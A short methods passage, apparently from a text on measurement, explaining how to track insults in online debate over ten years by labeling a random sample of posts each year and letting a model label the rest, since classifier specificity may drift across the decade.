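She could recover most of what she has lost by turning the question back into a labeling task. She would collect posts from each of the ten years, have people label a random sample from every year, and let the model label the rest. Each year would need its own sample because insults change, and if the model's specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.80 over the decade, debate would appear to get worse even if it hadn't.
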